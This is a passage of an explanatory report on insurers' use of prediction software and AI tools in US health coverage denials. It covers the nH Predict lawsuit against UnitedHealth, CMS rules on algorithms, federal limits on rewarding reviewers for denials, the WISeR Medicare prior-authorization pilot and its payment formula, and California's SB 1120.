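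The subcommittee's figures also cover prior authorization requests for several types of facility, whereas the plaintiffs mostly complain that UnitedHealthcare ended stays already under way. UnitedHealth says it uses nH Predict only for skilled nursing facilities, so the ninefold increase for those facilities is the most relevant figure, but it still concerns requests for care more than decisions to end it.

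Humana is not a clean comparison either, because Potter reports that naviHealth worked for Humana too. The Senate figures give good reason to examine what changed at UnitedHealthcare between 2019 and 2022, but they cannot show how much of the change nH Predict caused or whether a target for staff contributed.

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of nursing-home care and then stopped. Potter writes that the family paid for nearly a year of further care, until Lokken died. UnitedHealth admits it did not cover the services he received after the denial but denies that nH Predict made the decision.

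His estate is the lead plaintiff in the lawsuit, which began in November 2023. Other plaintiffs describe stays that UnitedHealthcare cut off after about eight to 19 days. The complaint also alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, a figure based on appeals. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone who bought one of the company's Medicare Advantage plans and lost benefits because of the tool since November 2019.

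Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims in February 2025. He held that the Medicare Act preempted, or displaced, the state laws on which those claims relied. To decide those claims, he would have had to consider whether patients were entitled to more care or whether the clinical decisions were reasonable. Two claims survived, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty to carry out a contract in good faith.

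The contract claims depend on the Evidence of Coverage, the document that tells members what their plan provides, which promised that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make decisions about their care. Tunheim reasoned that he could read UnitedHealthcare's own documents to decide whether it had kept that promise, without applying the Medicare Act. In June 2025 he refused to reconsider the ruling and confirmed that the claims covered only breaches of those documents.

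The plaintiffs in the Cigna case are making a similar argument from their plan documents. It may be less clear at naviHealth whether the people promised in the plan documents made the decisions, because coordinators are clinical staff and appear to have examined individual patients. A coordinator who studied a chart and then followed the estimate because she feared losing her job still took part in the decision. The naviHealth plaintiffs would need to persuade the court that, because of this pressure, the software effectively made the decision.

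### The fight over pay and disciplinary records

To prove this, the plaintiffs asked for documents on how naviHealth evaluated and paid its employees and any action it took against those who missed expectations. UnitedHealth agreed to hand over the performance criteria for medical directors who decided nursing-home stays. It objected to producing similar records for coordinators or disciplinary records for anyone.

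UnitedHealth's lawyers argued that disciplinary files are private and that naviHealth would have to search thousands of them by hand. The company keeps personnel records in at least three databases, with no single place to run a keyword search. Those records don't include managers' notes and may not include informal reprimands. These facts supported UnitedHealth's claim that a search would be burdensome and might find little. Because the records are incomplete, a clean file would also be weak evidence that nobody had warned a coordinator about her patients' long stays.

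Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ruled on the request on 9 March in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). She refused to make UnitedHealth produce the disciplinary records of every naviHealth employee because the plaintiffs had not shown a strong enough need for them. But she found documents about the coordinators "directly relevant" and ordered the company to produce records on evaluation, pay and discipline for coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-acute care.

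Those records go back to November 2017, well before naviHealth began working for UnitedHealthcare. Elkins wrote that changes in incentives, discipline and performance evaluations after the company adopted nH Predict were relevant to the claims. The plaintiffs can therefore look for a change in how naviHealth treated staff as well as individual punishments, but Elkins did not decide whether such a change had occurred.

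Elkins also ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents about nH Predict's development and purpose, and about any oversight by the company's internal AI Review Board. She denied the plaintiffs access to the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind the tool. The plaintiffs may therefore find out what naviHealth wanted nH Predict to do, but they will have difficulty checking how it arrived at a particular patient's estimate.

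UnitedHealth also had to name the coordinators and medical directors involved in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class. It had argued that naming everyone involved would mean identifying thousands of current and former staff. The employees named could say whether they felt free to exceed the estimate, which might reveal more than their personnel files do.

UnitedHealth originally had until 30 March to produce the documents. Elkins moved the deadline to 29 April after the company cited the difficulty of collecting nearly nine years of records, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The company received another extension in May under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026).

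### Class certification

The plaintiffs must still persuade the court to certify a class before they can represent other patients, which UnitedHealth says would be inappropriate. A class action needs questions that the court can answer for many people together, so UnitedHealth's account of medical directors making individual decisions may help it oppose certification as well as defend the case on the merits. Proof that all coordinators worked under the same target would help the plaintiffs show a common question, but they would still have to connect the target to patients' lost benefits.

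By 10 August, the two sides had not filed their arguments about certification. In its *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026), UnitedHealth Group asked to add a defence against a new theory of damages. It said the plaintiffs now accused it of obtaining inflated Medicare rates by giving regulators inaccurate information. The proposed defence was the filed-rate doctrine, which bars common-law claims that challenge rates a regulator has approved.

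The US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed that defence on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to submit their expert evidence. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, had set a deadline of 31 December for them to request class certification and a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. Those dates may change, because Elkins told both sides in September to propose changes to the remaining deadlines.

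## US federal rules on who may deny care and how reviewers are paid

Federal rules already address some of the complaints in patients' lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth. Depending on the type of coverage, the rules require a health professional to review a denial or forbid insurers from rewarding staff for refusing care. The rule closest to NORC's demand for reversal "without undue consequences" covers employer plans and individual policies but not Medicare Advantage, where naviHealth allegedly disciplined staff for departing from its predictions.

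### What Medicare Advantage plans may do with a prediction

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, issued a rule in April 2023 on how Medicare Advantage plans decide what to cover. It has applied since 1 January 2024. A plan must judge medical necessity from the patient's own medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes, using the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly. If those criteria are incomplete, a plan may write its own but must publish them and support them with current evidence.

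When a plan expects to deny coverage for lack of medical necessity, a health professional must also review the decision before the plan issues it. The regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Organization determinations*, requires the reviewer to have a current licence and "sufficient medical and other expertise", including knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria. The reviewer need not be a physician, and the regulation sets no minimum time for the review. A medical director who signed a denial after ten seconds might technically satisfy this requirement, though the plan would struggle to show that anyone had considered the patient's history.

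Insurers asked CMS whether the 2023 rule barred them from using algorithms or AI. CMS answered in *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo dated 6 February, that software may assist with a decision but the plan must make sure the software follows the coverage rules. An algorithm that decides from a larger data set "instead of the individual patient's medical history" would break those rules.

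One of the agency's examples was a tool that, like nH Predict, predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. A plan may use such a tool, but "that prediction alone cannot be used as the basis" for ending care. Before sending a notice that coverage will stop, the plan must reassess the patient and find that she no longer needs that level of care. For the woman with the broken hip and a 16.6-day estimate, the plan could not end coverage on day 17 just because the estimated period had passed. If she used the fast appeal available in these cases, the plan would have to prove that ending coverage was correct.

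CMS also wrote that plans cannot use AI to change their coverage criteria over time, because the published criteria are static. That appears to rule out NORC's learning model in Medicare Advantage, at least where the model tightens its own criteria for denial.

The word "alone" leaves plans some room to use the estimate. UnitedHealth says its coordinators use it to help decide when to review a patient, and the agency's answer doesn't forbid that. A plan may also show the estimate to the person doing the reassessment, who might then look for reasons to agree with it. The answer doesn't mention staff targets or discipline, so a coordinator could carry out the reassessment that CMS requires while worrying that another week of care would make her miss a target.

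### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The Biden administration proposed further rules on AI in Medicare Advantage in 2024, but the Trump administration did not adopt them. CMS's *Contract Year 2026 Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage Program* (2025) lists "Guardrails for Artificial Intelligence" among the provisions the agency dropped. Patil and Graham explain in *The Trump Administration’s First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage* that the proposal would have barred plans from discriminating against enrollees when using AI. Because it concerned discrimination, it would probably have done little to give reviewers more time, authority or job security.

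The 2025 rule bars plans from reopening an approved hospital admission except for obvious error or fraud. So if a medical director overrides the software and approves an admission, the plan generally has to honour that approval even if it later gathers information that would have supported a denial. CMS also clarified that patients can appeal decisions a plan makes during treatment, which would include naviHealth's decisions about continued stays.

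In April 2026, CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026) removed some checks on how plans use prior authorization. The committee overseeing a plan's utilization review no longer has to include an expert in health equity. Plans also no longer have to analyse each year how prior authorization affects enrollees with certain social risk factors, or publish the results. Most of the rule's provisions apply to coverage from January 2027, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rule* (2026). A large difference between groups in those analyses might have led someone to ask whether reviewers could overrule software, though the analyses themselves would not have shown this.

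The 2023 rule and the 2024 guidance remained in place after these changes, and KFF still counted them among the federal protections in May 2026. CMS proposed a rule on prior authorization for drugs in April and issued more proposals for Medicare Advantage in November (Minemyer, 2026, *CMS issues Medicare Advantage proposals aimed at boosting competition*).

### The ban on favouring reviewers who deny

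In 2010 the federal health, labor and treasury departments added a conflict-of-interest rule to the claims and appeals procedures that health plans must follow. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021) requires plans to decide cases in "a manner designed to ensure the independence and impartiality of the persons involved". Plans therefore must not base decisions about "hiring, compensation, termination, promotion, or other similar matters" on "the likelihood that the individual will support the denial of benefits".

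The rule applies to employer health plans, including self-insured ones, which pay claims themselves. The departments extended it to individual policies in the Federal Register's *Interim Final Rules for Group Health Plans and Health Insurance Issuers* (2010). The rule exempts "grandfathered" plans, which are older plans that the 2010 Affordable Care Act excused from many of its requirements.

The Labor Department later adopted nearly identical wording for disability benefits, covering claims filed after 1 April 2018. Disability insurers had objected that their work was different because computers decided most medical claims with little or no human involvement, while people studied disability files. The department replied in the Federal Register (2016) that an insurer's conflict of interest could distort a decision whether the process was highly automated or involved people more.

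It also explained that the disability rule protects the independence of experts who advise on a claim as well as the people who decide it, including those who work for outside companies. A plan that hires a claims administrator must take steps, such as contract terms and monitoring, to ensure that the administrator does not favour staff who are likely to support denials. The health rule uses almost the same words, so a nurse who prepares files for a medical director would have a good argument that it covers her too, even though she does not sign the decisions.

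Some commenters wanted numerical limits. One suggested that medical consultants certify that no more than 20% of their income came from reviewing files for insurers or self-funded disability plans. Others wanted plans to disclose how often they had used a particular vendor. The department accepted that more specific standards might add protection but declined to adopt them. It said the health rule contained no such limits and that it would need to propose them and seek public comment first.

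A separate rule, *Coverage and authorization of services* in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal regulations), applies to Medicaid managed-care plans, the private plans that states hire to cover many Medicaid patients. It requires an individual with "appropriate expertise" to make any decision to deny a request or approve less than the provider asked for. Pay for people or companies that conduct utilization review must not be "structured so as to provide incentives" to "deny, limit, or discontinue medically necessary services".

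The Medicaid rule covers fewer kinds of pressure than the employer rule because it concerns only compensation. But it can apply to a pay scheme that encourages denials even if the insurer adopted the scheme for another reason. Under the employer rule, a patient would have to link a reviewer's pay or dismissal to the reviewer's likely support for denials.

### Bonuses, quotas and discipline

Plans clearly may not pay claims adjudicators bonuses based on how many claims they deny. The government gave this as an example of a prohibited practice in both 2010 and 2016, and the Medicaid rule also bars it. A reviewer paid this way would earn the same bonus for refusing care the patient needed as for refusing unnecessary care, even if the plan said it wanted to reward only correct denials.

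A bonus for keeping spending down is a little harder to judge. The employer rule does not mention savings, and an insurer could say it was rewarding efficiency. But that argument would look weak if the reviewer could save money only through denials, because the bonus would then depend on supporting them. The Medicaid wording fits this case more easily, since the bonus gives the reviewer a reason to deny care, whatever the plan calls it.

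It is much less certain that the rule bars quotas. Suppose an employer plan's administrator requires ten decisions an hour and dismisses a physician who makes six. She may be slow because she reads the whole file and finds grounds for approval that her colleagues miss. But the rule bars personnel decisions "based upon" a reviewer's likely support for denials, and the administrator would say it considered only her speed.

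The reviewer could instead rely on the broader requirement that plans decide claims in a way designed to ensure independence and impartiality. If nurses hand her finished denials and she has six minutes to find any reason to overturn each one, the quota favours upholding them. The administrator could reply that haste causes mistakes in both directions and has nothing to do with impartiality. The wording of the requirement doesn't settle which of them is right.

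eCFR's *Claims procedure* might also help her, because it requires safeguards to "ensure and to verify" that decisions follow the plan documents. A quota that left no time to read those documents would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. But this argument concerns the accuracy of the plan's process, and it would not necessarily stop the administrator from dismissing her.

Whether the Medicaid rule allows per-case pay could depend on how long denials and approvals take. Suppose a plan pays a contract reviewer $10 per case, and a denial takes her four minutes while an approval takes six. She would earn $150 an hour by denying everything and $100 by approving everything, so she would have a financial reason to deny. If approvals were quicker, the same contract would give her a reason to approve. Cigna and its former medical directors disagreed about which was quicker, and a regulator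 would need timing data to decide.

The Medicaid rule concerns how compensation is structured, so it would be harder to apply if the plan instead paid a fixed salary and dismissed people who missed the quota. Shorter deadlines may also make quotas more attractive to managers. For contract periods starting in 2026 or later, Medicaid plans must make standard decisions within seven days, down from 14. They can take up to 14 more days if they justify a need for further information and show that the delay is in the patient's interest.

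Iowa Total Care, a Medicaid plan, promises in *Incentives Prohibited* that it does not reward reviewers, including those who work for companies it hires, for issuing denials. This assurance is narrow, because the plan could keep it and still dismiss reviewers who worked too slowly.

Disciplining reviewers for departing from a software prediction falls between the other two practices. If a plan punished reviewers only for approving more care than the software predicted, the employer rule would very probably forbid it, because the plan would be deciding who kept a job based on who was willing to deny care.

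A plan that punished departures from the forecast in either direction could offer a better defence. It might say that it wanted consistency, because the claims regulation requires safeguards so that plans apply their provisions consistently to similar claimants where appropriate. A weakness in this defence is that a forecast based on how long other patients stayed is not a plan provision.

If software approves the easy requests and sends only likely denials to a person, every disagreement with the software is an approval. A policy of disciplining reviewers who disagree too often would then punish only approvals, even if the policy never mentioned them. Because agreeing with the software would mean supporting a denial, a patient would have a strong argument under the employer rule, though the government has not given this example and an insurer would still say that it was measuring accuracy.

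Length-of-stay targets are a less clear case, because a coordinator can miss a prediction by approving too few days as well as too many. A plan that counted both as misses could more plausibly argue that its targets were neutral. The Medicaid rule would apply most clearly if missing the target reduced someone's bonus, and less clearly if it led only to a warning.

Even a plain violation may be hard to discover, because a denial letter gives the reasons for the decision but does not ordinarily include how the insurer pays or disciplines the reviewer. In the disability rule, the Labor Department said that the impartiality requirement did not change which documents a plan must give claimants. The department left open what a court could order the plan to disclose.

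A patient who did find out that an employer health plan had not strictly followed the claims rules could skip the rest of the internal appeal and go to an outside reviewer or to court. Plans are excused for minor, harmless violations made for good cause during a good-faith exchange with the patient, but not for a pattern or practice of violations. These provisions do much less for the reviewer and do not give a dismissed physician her job back.

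### Full and fair review in self-insured plans

Most workers with employer coverage are in self-insured plans, according to KFF. State insurance laws mostly do not apply to these plans, so their members depend heavily on ERISA, the federal benefits law that also governs the Cigna lawsuits. ERISA entitles a person whose claim is denied to a "full and fair review".

Under the claims regulation, a patient has at least 180 days to appeal, can submit new evidence, and can get the relevant documents free of charge. The person deciding the appeal must not defer to the original denial, and cannot be the person who made it or that person's subordinate. If the denial involved medical judgement, the decision-maker must consult a health professional with suitable training who did not advise on the original decision and is not the subordinate of anyone who did. Before the plan issues a final denial based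 on new evidence or a new rationale, it must share that evidence or rationale with the patient in time for a reply.

That describes independent judgement much more fully than the Medicare Advantage rule does, but it applies only after a denial. For the initial decision, the regulation sets deadlines and requires an explanation, but it does not require a clinician to decide. A self-insured plan could let software issue the first denial and still provide a proper appeal. The patient would have to start that appeal, and Cigna expected few people to do so after a PxDx denial.

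The duty to explain denials may limit what software can do on its own. When a plan denies care as medically unnecessary, it must explain the clinical judgement, "applying the terms of the plan to the claimant's medical circumstances", or offer to do so on request. If nobody considered those circumstances, the plan might struggle to write an honest explanation. But KFF notes that the government has not said what a "full and fair" review requires when a plan uses AI. A plan might argue that its software applied the terms correctly.

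In a case against UMR, a large administrator of employer plans, the Labor Department alleged that the company had automatically denied claims in bulk without evaluating whether each was medically necessary under the terms of the plan, according to KFF. The department argued that this broke ERISA's claims rules and UMR's fiduciary duty to act in the interests of plan members. The process did not necessarily involve AI, but allegedly no human reviewed the claims before UMR denied them.

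The case ended in a settlement that set up a fund to compensate members for improper denials. It is evidence that the department was willing to treat automatic bulk denial as a violation of existing law, without waiting for a rule on AI. Because the parties settled, no court decided how much human review would have been enough. An administrator that had a physician sign each batch of denials, as Cigna did, could argue that its process differed from the one alleged in the UMR case. The department could answer that a signature is not an individual evaluation, much as Judge Drozd reasoned in the Cigna case.

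Employers also have a duty to monitor the companies that run their plans. In principle, an employer could ask its administrator how many cases each reviewer decides in an hour and how often reviewers reject the software's output. KFF reports that courts and regulators have rarely applied these fiduciary standards to employer health plans, and that members have not succeeded in suing employers over them. An employer that pays its own claims saves money when its administrator denies them, which may make it less likely to ask.

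### The insurers' 2025 pledge

In June 2025, dozens of insurers made a voluntary commitment, announced by the Trump administration, to improve prior authorization. Among other things, they promised that medical professionals would review prior authorization denials involving clinical issues.

A promise about prior authorization would not affect PxDx, which checks bills after treatment. It might not change much at naviHealth either, since UnitedHealth says only medical directors can deny care there. The promise could matter more at an insurer that had let software issue clinical denials by itself.

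The insurers' later commitments mostly concern speed and paperwork. Thornton (2026), in *AHIP's Jeanette Thornton on Prior Authorization Reform, Midterms*, describes an April 2026 agreement to standardize electronic requests for most medical services, which plans will start to adopt in January 2027. LaPointe (2026), in *5 major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations*, reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and other large employers agreed in October to change prior authorization in their self-funded plans. A standard electronic request could help a reviewer if it brought up the right records, but it could also help an insurer decide more cases without a human reviewer.

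Sausser and Rayasam (2026), in *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process*, found that some insurers chose not to sign an update to the pledge less than a year after making it. Declining to sign does not mean that an insurer broke its original promise, but it shows how easily insurers can leave a voluntary arrangement.

Published data on denials cannot show whether insurers kept the promise about medical professionals, because denial rates don't identify who reviewed the cases. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that insurers denied at least one in eight standard prior authorization requests in 2025 across Medicare Advantage, Medicaid managed care and the federally run insurance marketplaces, with rates varying widely by insurer. Roughly half of that year had also passed before the insurers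 made their pledge.

Medicaid plans must now publish the share of requests they approve, deny and approve after appeal, along with their average and median decision times. They do not have to publish how often a reviewer rejected a recommendation to deny. Decision times run from the day a request arrives, so a request that waited six days in a queue before a physician reviewed it for ten seconds would count as a six-day decision.

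## WISeR: AI-assisted prior authorization in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, that introduced it for 13 types of service in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six technology companies review the requests using AI or similar tools. CMS pays them a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse a request, and nothing when they approve one. A clinician must review every refusal before it goes out, but that clinician works for the company refusing the request.

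### The path of a request

CMS assigned one company to each state: Cohere Health to Texas, Genzeon to New Jersey, Humata Health to Oklahoma, Innovaccer to Ohio, Virtix Health to Washington and Zyter to Arizona. CMS's *WISeR Provider and Supplier Operational Guide* (2026) lists the services, which include steroid injections for back pain, fusion of the neck vertebrae, several implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS chose services that are usually elective and already had published coverage criteria. It postponed two others, deep brain stimulation and a procedure to relieve pressure in the lower spine.

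Suppose a surgeon in Ohio wants to perform keyhole surgery on an arthritic knee. CMS asks for records showing that the arthritis is early or less severe and that the patient has symptoms beyond pain, such as a knee that locks. The surgeon sends the records to Innovaccer, the company that reviews the request, either directly or through the contractor that processes Medicare claims in Ohio. Under CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), software may approve the request without a person, but a clinician must review it before the company can refuse it. The company should normally decide within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.

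CMS calls an approval a "provisional affirmation" and a refusal a "non-affirmation." If Innovaccer refuses a request because the surgeon's notes don't mention that the knee locks, she can add the missing information and resubmit as often as she likes. She can also ask to discuss the request with a clinician who has expertise in the condition.

A formal appeal is riskier, because Medicare allows appeals only after it has denied a claim. The surgeon would have to operate anyway, submit the claim, wait for the claims contractor to deny it and then appeal. If she lost, the patient or the hospital would bear the cost.

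She could also operate without requesting prior authorization. The claims contractor would then hold her bill while Innovaccer asked for the records and decided whether Medicare should pay.

### How the companies earn money

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the payment formula. CMS starts with a benchmark, which is usually the average amount Medicare paid in that state over the previous 12 months when a patient had the service. It then subtracts a discount equal to the share of claims for the service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, since it would probably have saved that money without the pilot. The company receives a quarter of what remains, adjusted for quality:

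payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The quality multiplier is 100% for a company that earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for one that earns 60% to 84%, and 90% for one that earns less. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* says that the score reflects how accurate and timely the company's decisions are, and that CMS audits decisions against Medicare's coverage criteria. Even a company with the worst possible score would receive 90% of the full payment under the formula, but CMS can also withhold payments, demand a corrective plan or remove the company from the pilot.

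CMS pays the company nothing for a refusal if the company approves a resubmission that the doctor sent within 120 days, or if someone successfully appeals the denied claim. If CMS has already paid for that refusal, it takes the money back. It also pays only once for repeated refusals of the same request within the 120 days.

After 120 days, CMS treats another request for the same care as new, so the company could earn a second payment for refusing it. If the company approved the new request, it would apparently keep the payment for the original refusal, even though Medicare would now be paying for the care.

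### What one reversed refusal costs a company

Suppose the benchmark for the knee operation is $4,000, the discount is 3% and the company has a full quality score. The company would earn $4,000 × 0.97 × 0.25, or $970, from a refusal that stands. If the surgeon resubmits two weeks later and the company approves the operation, it earns nothing from the request and has to pay for the second review, which might cost $100.

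But the company would have earned nothing if it had approved the operation at the start, so the reversed refusal costs it only the $100.

Suppose the company refuses 100 borderline requests and later approves 30 of them on resubmission, while the other doctors give up. It earns $67,900 from the 70 refusals that stand and spends $3,000 on second reviews. On these figures, refusing the requests would be more profitable than approving them all unless the company reversed about 91 of the 100 refusals.

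CMS argues that the cost of repeated reviews encourages companies to decide correctly the first time. That would be more convincing if a second review cost nearly as much as the payment for a refusal. According to an information sheet posted by Warren County, NJ, apparently in CMS's own words, companies "will be financially penalized for inappropriate denials". The quality multiplier is one such penalty, but it is small. A company paid $970 for each of 1,000 refusals would earn $970,000 with a full quality score and $48,500 less at the 95% level. It could make up the difference with 53 more refusals that nobody reversed.

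The threat of losing the contract is probably a stronger deterrent than the formula. How strong that threat is depends on how many decisions CMS audits and how readily it acts on what it finds.

### The clinician who reviews a refusal

The operational guide requires "human clinicians with relevant clinical expertise" to review a refusal before the company issues it. The request for applications gives the example of a board-certified orthopaedic surgeon reviewing resubmitted requests for knee surgery. This is stricter than letting any licensed professional sign a refusal, and it should help with the complaint that reviewers have never treated the condition.

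The participant guide describes the clinician's task as a medical review to "confirm" that the request does not meet Medicare's criteria. The word suggests that a person or software has already reached that conclusion. A clinician who cannot confirm it presumably has the authority to stop the refusal, but the guide doesn't describe what happens next. It sets no minimum time for the review and doesn't say whether the clinician should read the records before seeing the software's assessment. It also doesn't require a different clinician to handle the surgeon's request for a discussion.

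CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider Factsheet* states that the reviewing clinicians are "employed by these companies". The participant guide does not protect a clinician who departs from the software, and it does not limit how a company pays or disciplines its reviewers. Each company's Participation Agreement with CMS takes precedence over the guide and could contain such protections. The conflict-of-interest policy described in CMS's request for applications applies to members of a company's governing body, who must regularly disclose their financial interests.

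The software may approve requests but may not deny them without a clinician, so a clinician who rejects a proposed denial is always approving care. On the assumed figures, doing this ten times in a day could cost her employer up to $9,700 in revenue. There is no public evidence that any of the six companies has punished a reviewer for this, and a company worried about its audits might welcome her caution. But the federal ban on favouring reviewers who are likely to support denials does not cover traditional Medicare.

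The contrast with Medicaid is sharper, because a Medicaid managed-care plan that used the WISeR formula would struggle to defend it under the Medicaid rule on reviewers' pay. CMS could answer that it pays companies only for refusing care that Medicare does not cover. In practice, though, it pays for any refusal that no one reverses, including a wrong one that stands because the patient gave up.

CMS does not appear to have published override rates for the pilot, meaning how often a clinician rejects a proposed refusal before it goes out. Under its request for applications, companies may have to report measures such as how many requests they approve and refuse, how long they take, how many resubmissions they receive and how often they reverse their own refusals. These examples do not include override rates, since the reversals happen after the doctor has received the refusal.

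### Backlogs and missing letters

Much of the public evidence about the pilot's first months comes from a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for CMS's records in March 2026 and released about 1,000 pages in September. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) wrote for the EFF that the records showed widespread delays and denials, "operational chaos" and reports of patient harm. The records include complaints from doctors and hospitals, which can reveal serious failures but not how common they were.

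The EFF released more records in October, and Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, used them to argue for stronger legal limits on automated decisions by government. They include letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, a Newsweek article, describes what CMS told each company:

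- **Genzeon** had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter on 6 February, some of them 23 days old.
- **Zyter** had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients, CMS wrote on 27 February.
- **Virtix** had sent blank or incomplete letters, and its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following CMS's guidance.
- **Innovaccer** had not opened its online portal by 5 February, a month after the original deadline. CMS threatened to withhold its payments.

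Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. Zyter said it had joined the pilot about a month after the others and that its problems were technical and did not affect clinical review. The problems may not have affected the decisions themselves, but a surgeon cannot correct a refusal she never receives, and if the letter is blank, she has to guess what was missing. An approved resubmission cancels the company's payment only within 120 days of the decision, so late delivery of a refusal also uses up that time.

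The letters do not include the number of patients who went without care they needed. The Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals in April, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, published the results. Hospitals said that procedures they had once completed in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. The survey was small, and the association represents hospitals. Some of the longer waits may have included resubmissions, but even four weeks is much longer than three days.

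### A fall in the targeted services

Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with others in an October study in the medical journal JAMA. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, reports that in the pilot's first six months, the use of epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states. The use of other targeted services fell by about 20%. The use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly, so the pilot likely caused much of the decline.

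The study does not give a refusal rate. Some patients may have been refused or still been waiting for a decision, and some doctors may have stopped offering the procedures to avoid the paperwork. The data also included patients who were not in Medicare, so the percentages do not isolate the change among Medicare patients. A count of procedures also cannot show whether the procedures not performed were unnecessary. Levin-Scherz notes that experts consider all of the services low-value, although some patients might benefit from them.

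Olsen (2026) reports in *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* that Democrats in Congress asked CMS for more data in June. CMS does not appear to have published regular figures on how many requests each company receives, refuses and later approves. Those figures would help separate refusals from delays, but they would leave out requests that doctors decided not to make.

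### The government's case

CMS argues that traditional Medicare rewards doctors for providing more services, including ones that don't help patients or that expose them to needless surgery. In its request for applications, CMS cites an estimate that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. It also points to Medicare's earlier uses of prior authorization. Medicare's spending on a group of outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, fell from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023. An evaluation of prior authorization for repeated ambulance rides found no increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths.

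This is reasonable evidence that prior authorization can reduce spending, sometimes without measurable harm. It is weaker evidence about the effects of paying reviewers a share of the savings. Hanson notes that Medicare pays its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews, so they do not earn more by refusing. CMS itself calls the evidence on AI in this area "nascent". One of its examples is a Massachusetts insurer that processed 88% of hip and knee requests in real time, which is evidence of speed but not of accurate refusals.

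The pilot may also save less than intended. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, KFF expected a modest effect in the first year, because relatively few patients use the services, and skin substitutes account for the vast majority of the spending. Most of the growth in that spending has come from rising prices, which prior authorization does not directly change.

### Objections and attempts to stop the pilot

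In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), doctors and patients describe the WISeR pilot as "horrendous" and full of red tape. Yaver (2026) argues in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that the program delays critical care for the patients who need it most. She notes that the government announced WISeR within days of celebrating private insurers' pledge to reduce prior authorization.

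Since April, CMS has let companies approve some services in a request and reject others. Before that, a company that rejected one service had to refuse the whole request. Since July, doctors who submit at least ten requests and have at least 90% of them approved can qualify for an exemption. CMS doesn't pay companies for refusing an exempt doctor's request, so they have a slight incentive to keep doctors below the threshold.

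CMS may also expand the pilot. *The Secret Plan to Hand Your Medicare Over to AI* (Wolf, 2026) describes a proposal to add cancer treatment, some heart procedures and emergency air transport, which appeared in an internal planning document that the EFF obtained. In its 2025 request for applications, CMS had said it was trying to exclude services where a delay could put patients at risk, and cited cancer care as an example of where prior authorization "may inhibit care".

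Members of Congress have tried two ways to end the pilot. CMS launched it with a Federal Register notice, *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), which relied on the agency's power to test new ways of paying for care and waived limits on prior authorization. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the notice in a May decision reproduced in the Congressional Record (2026). Hanson reports that GAO concluded the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, then proposed a resolution to repeal WISeR, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 along party lines against taking it up.

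The other way to stop WISeR is through the federal budget. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would bar federal money for WISeR or any similar program in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, which gives opponents another chance to add the ban to a spending bill before Democrats take control of both houses on 3 January.

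## US state laws requiring human review of health coverage denials

Since 1 January 2025, California's Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has barred software from denying care as medically unnecessary, a decision it reserves for licensed clinicians. At least a dozen other states have passed laws on insurers' use of AI or human review of denials since 2024. Some require the clinician to exercise independent judgement, while others only forbid insurers from relying on AI alone. Legislators paid much less attention to what happens to clinicians who disagree with the software.

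### California's SB 1120

California's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) amended the state law that the plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely on. That law already allowed only licensed clinicians to deny care as not medically necessary. SB 1120 added that the clinician must decide "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

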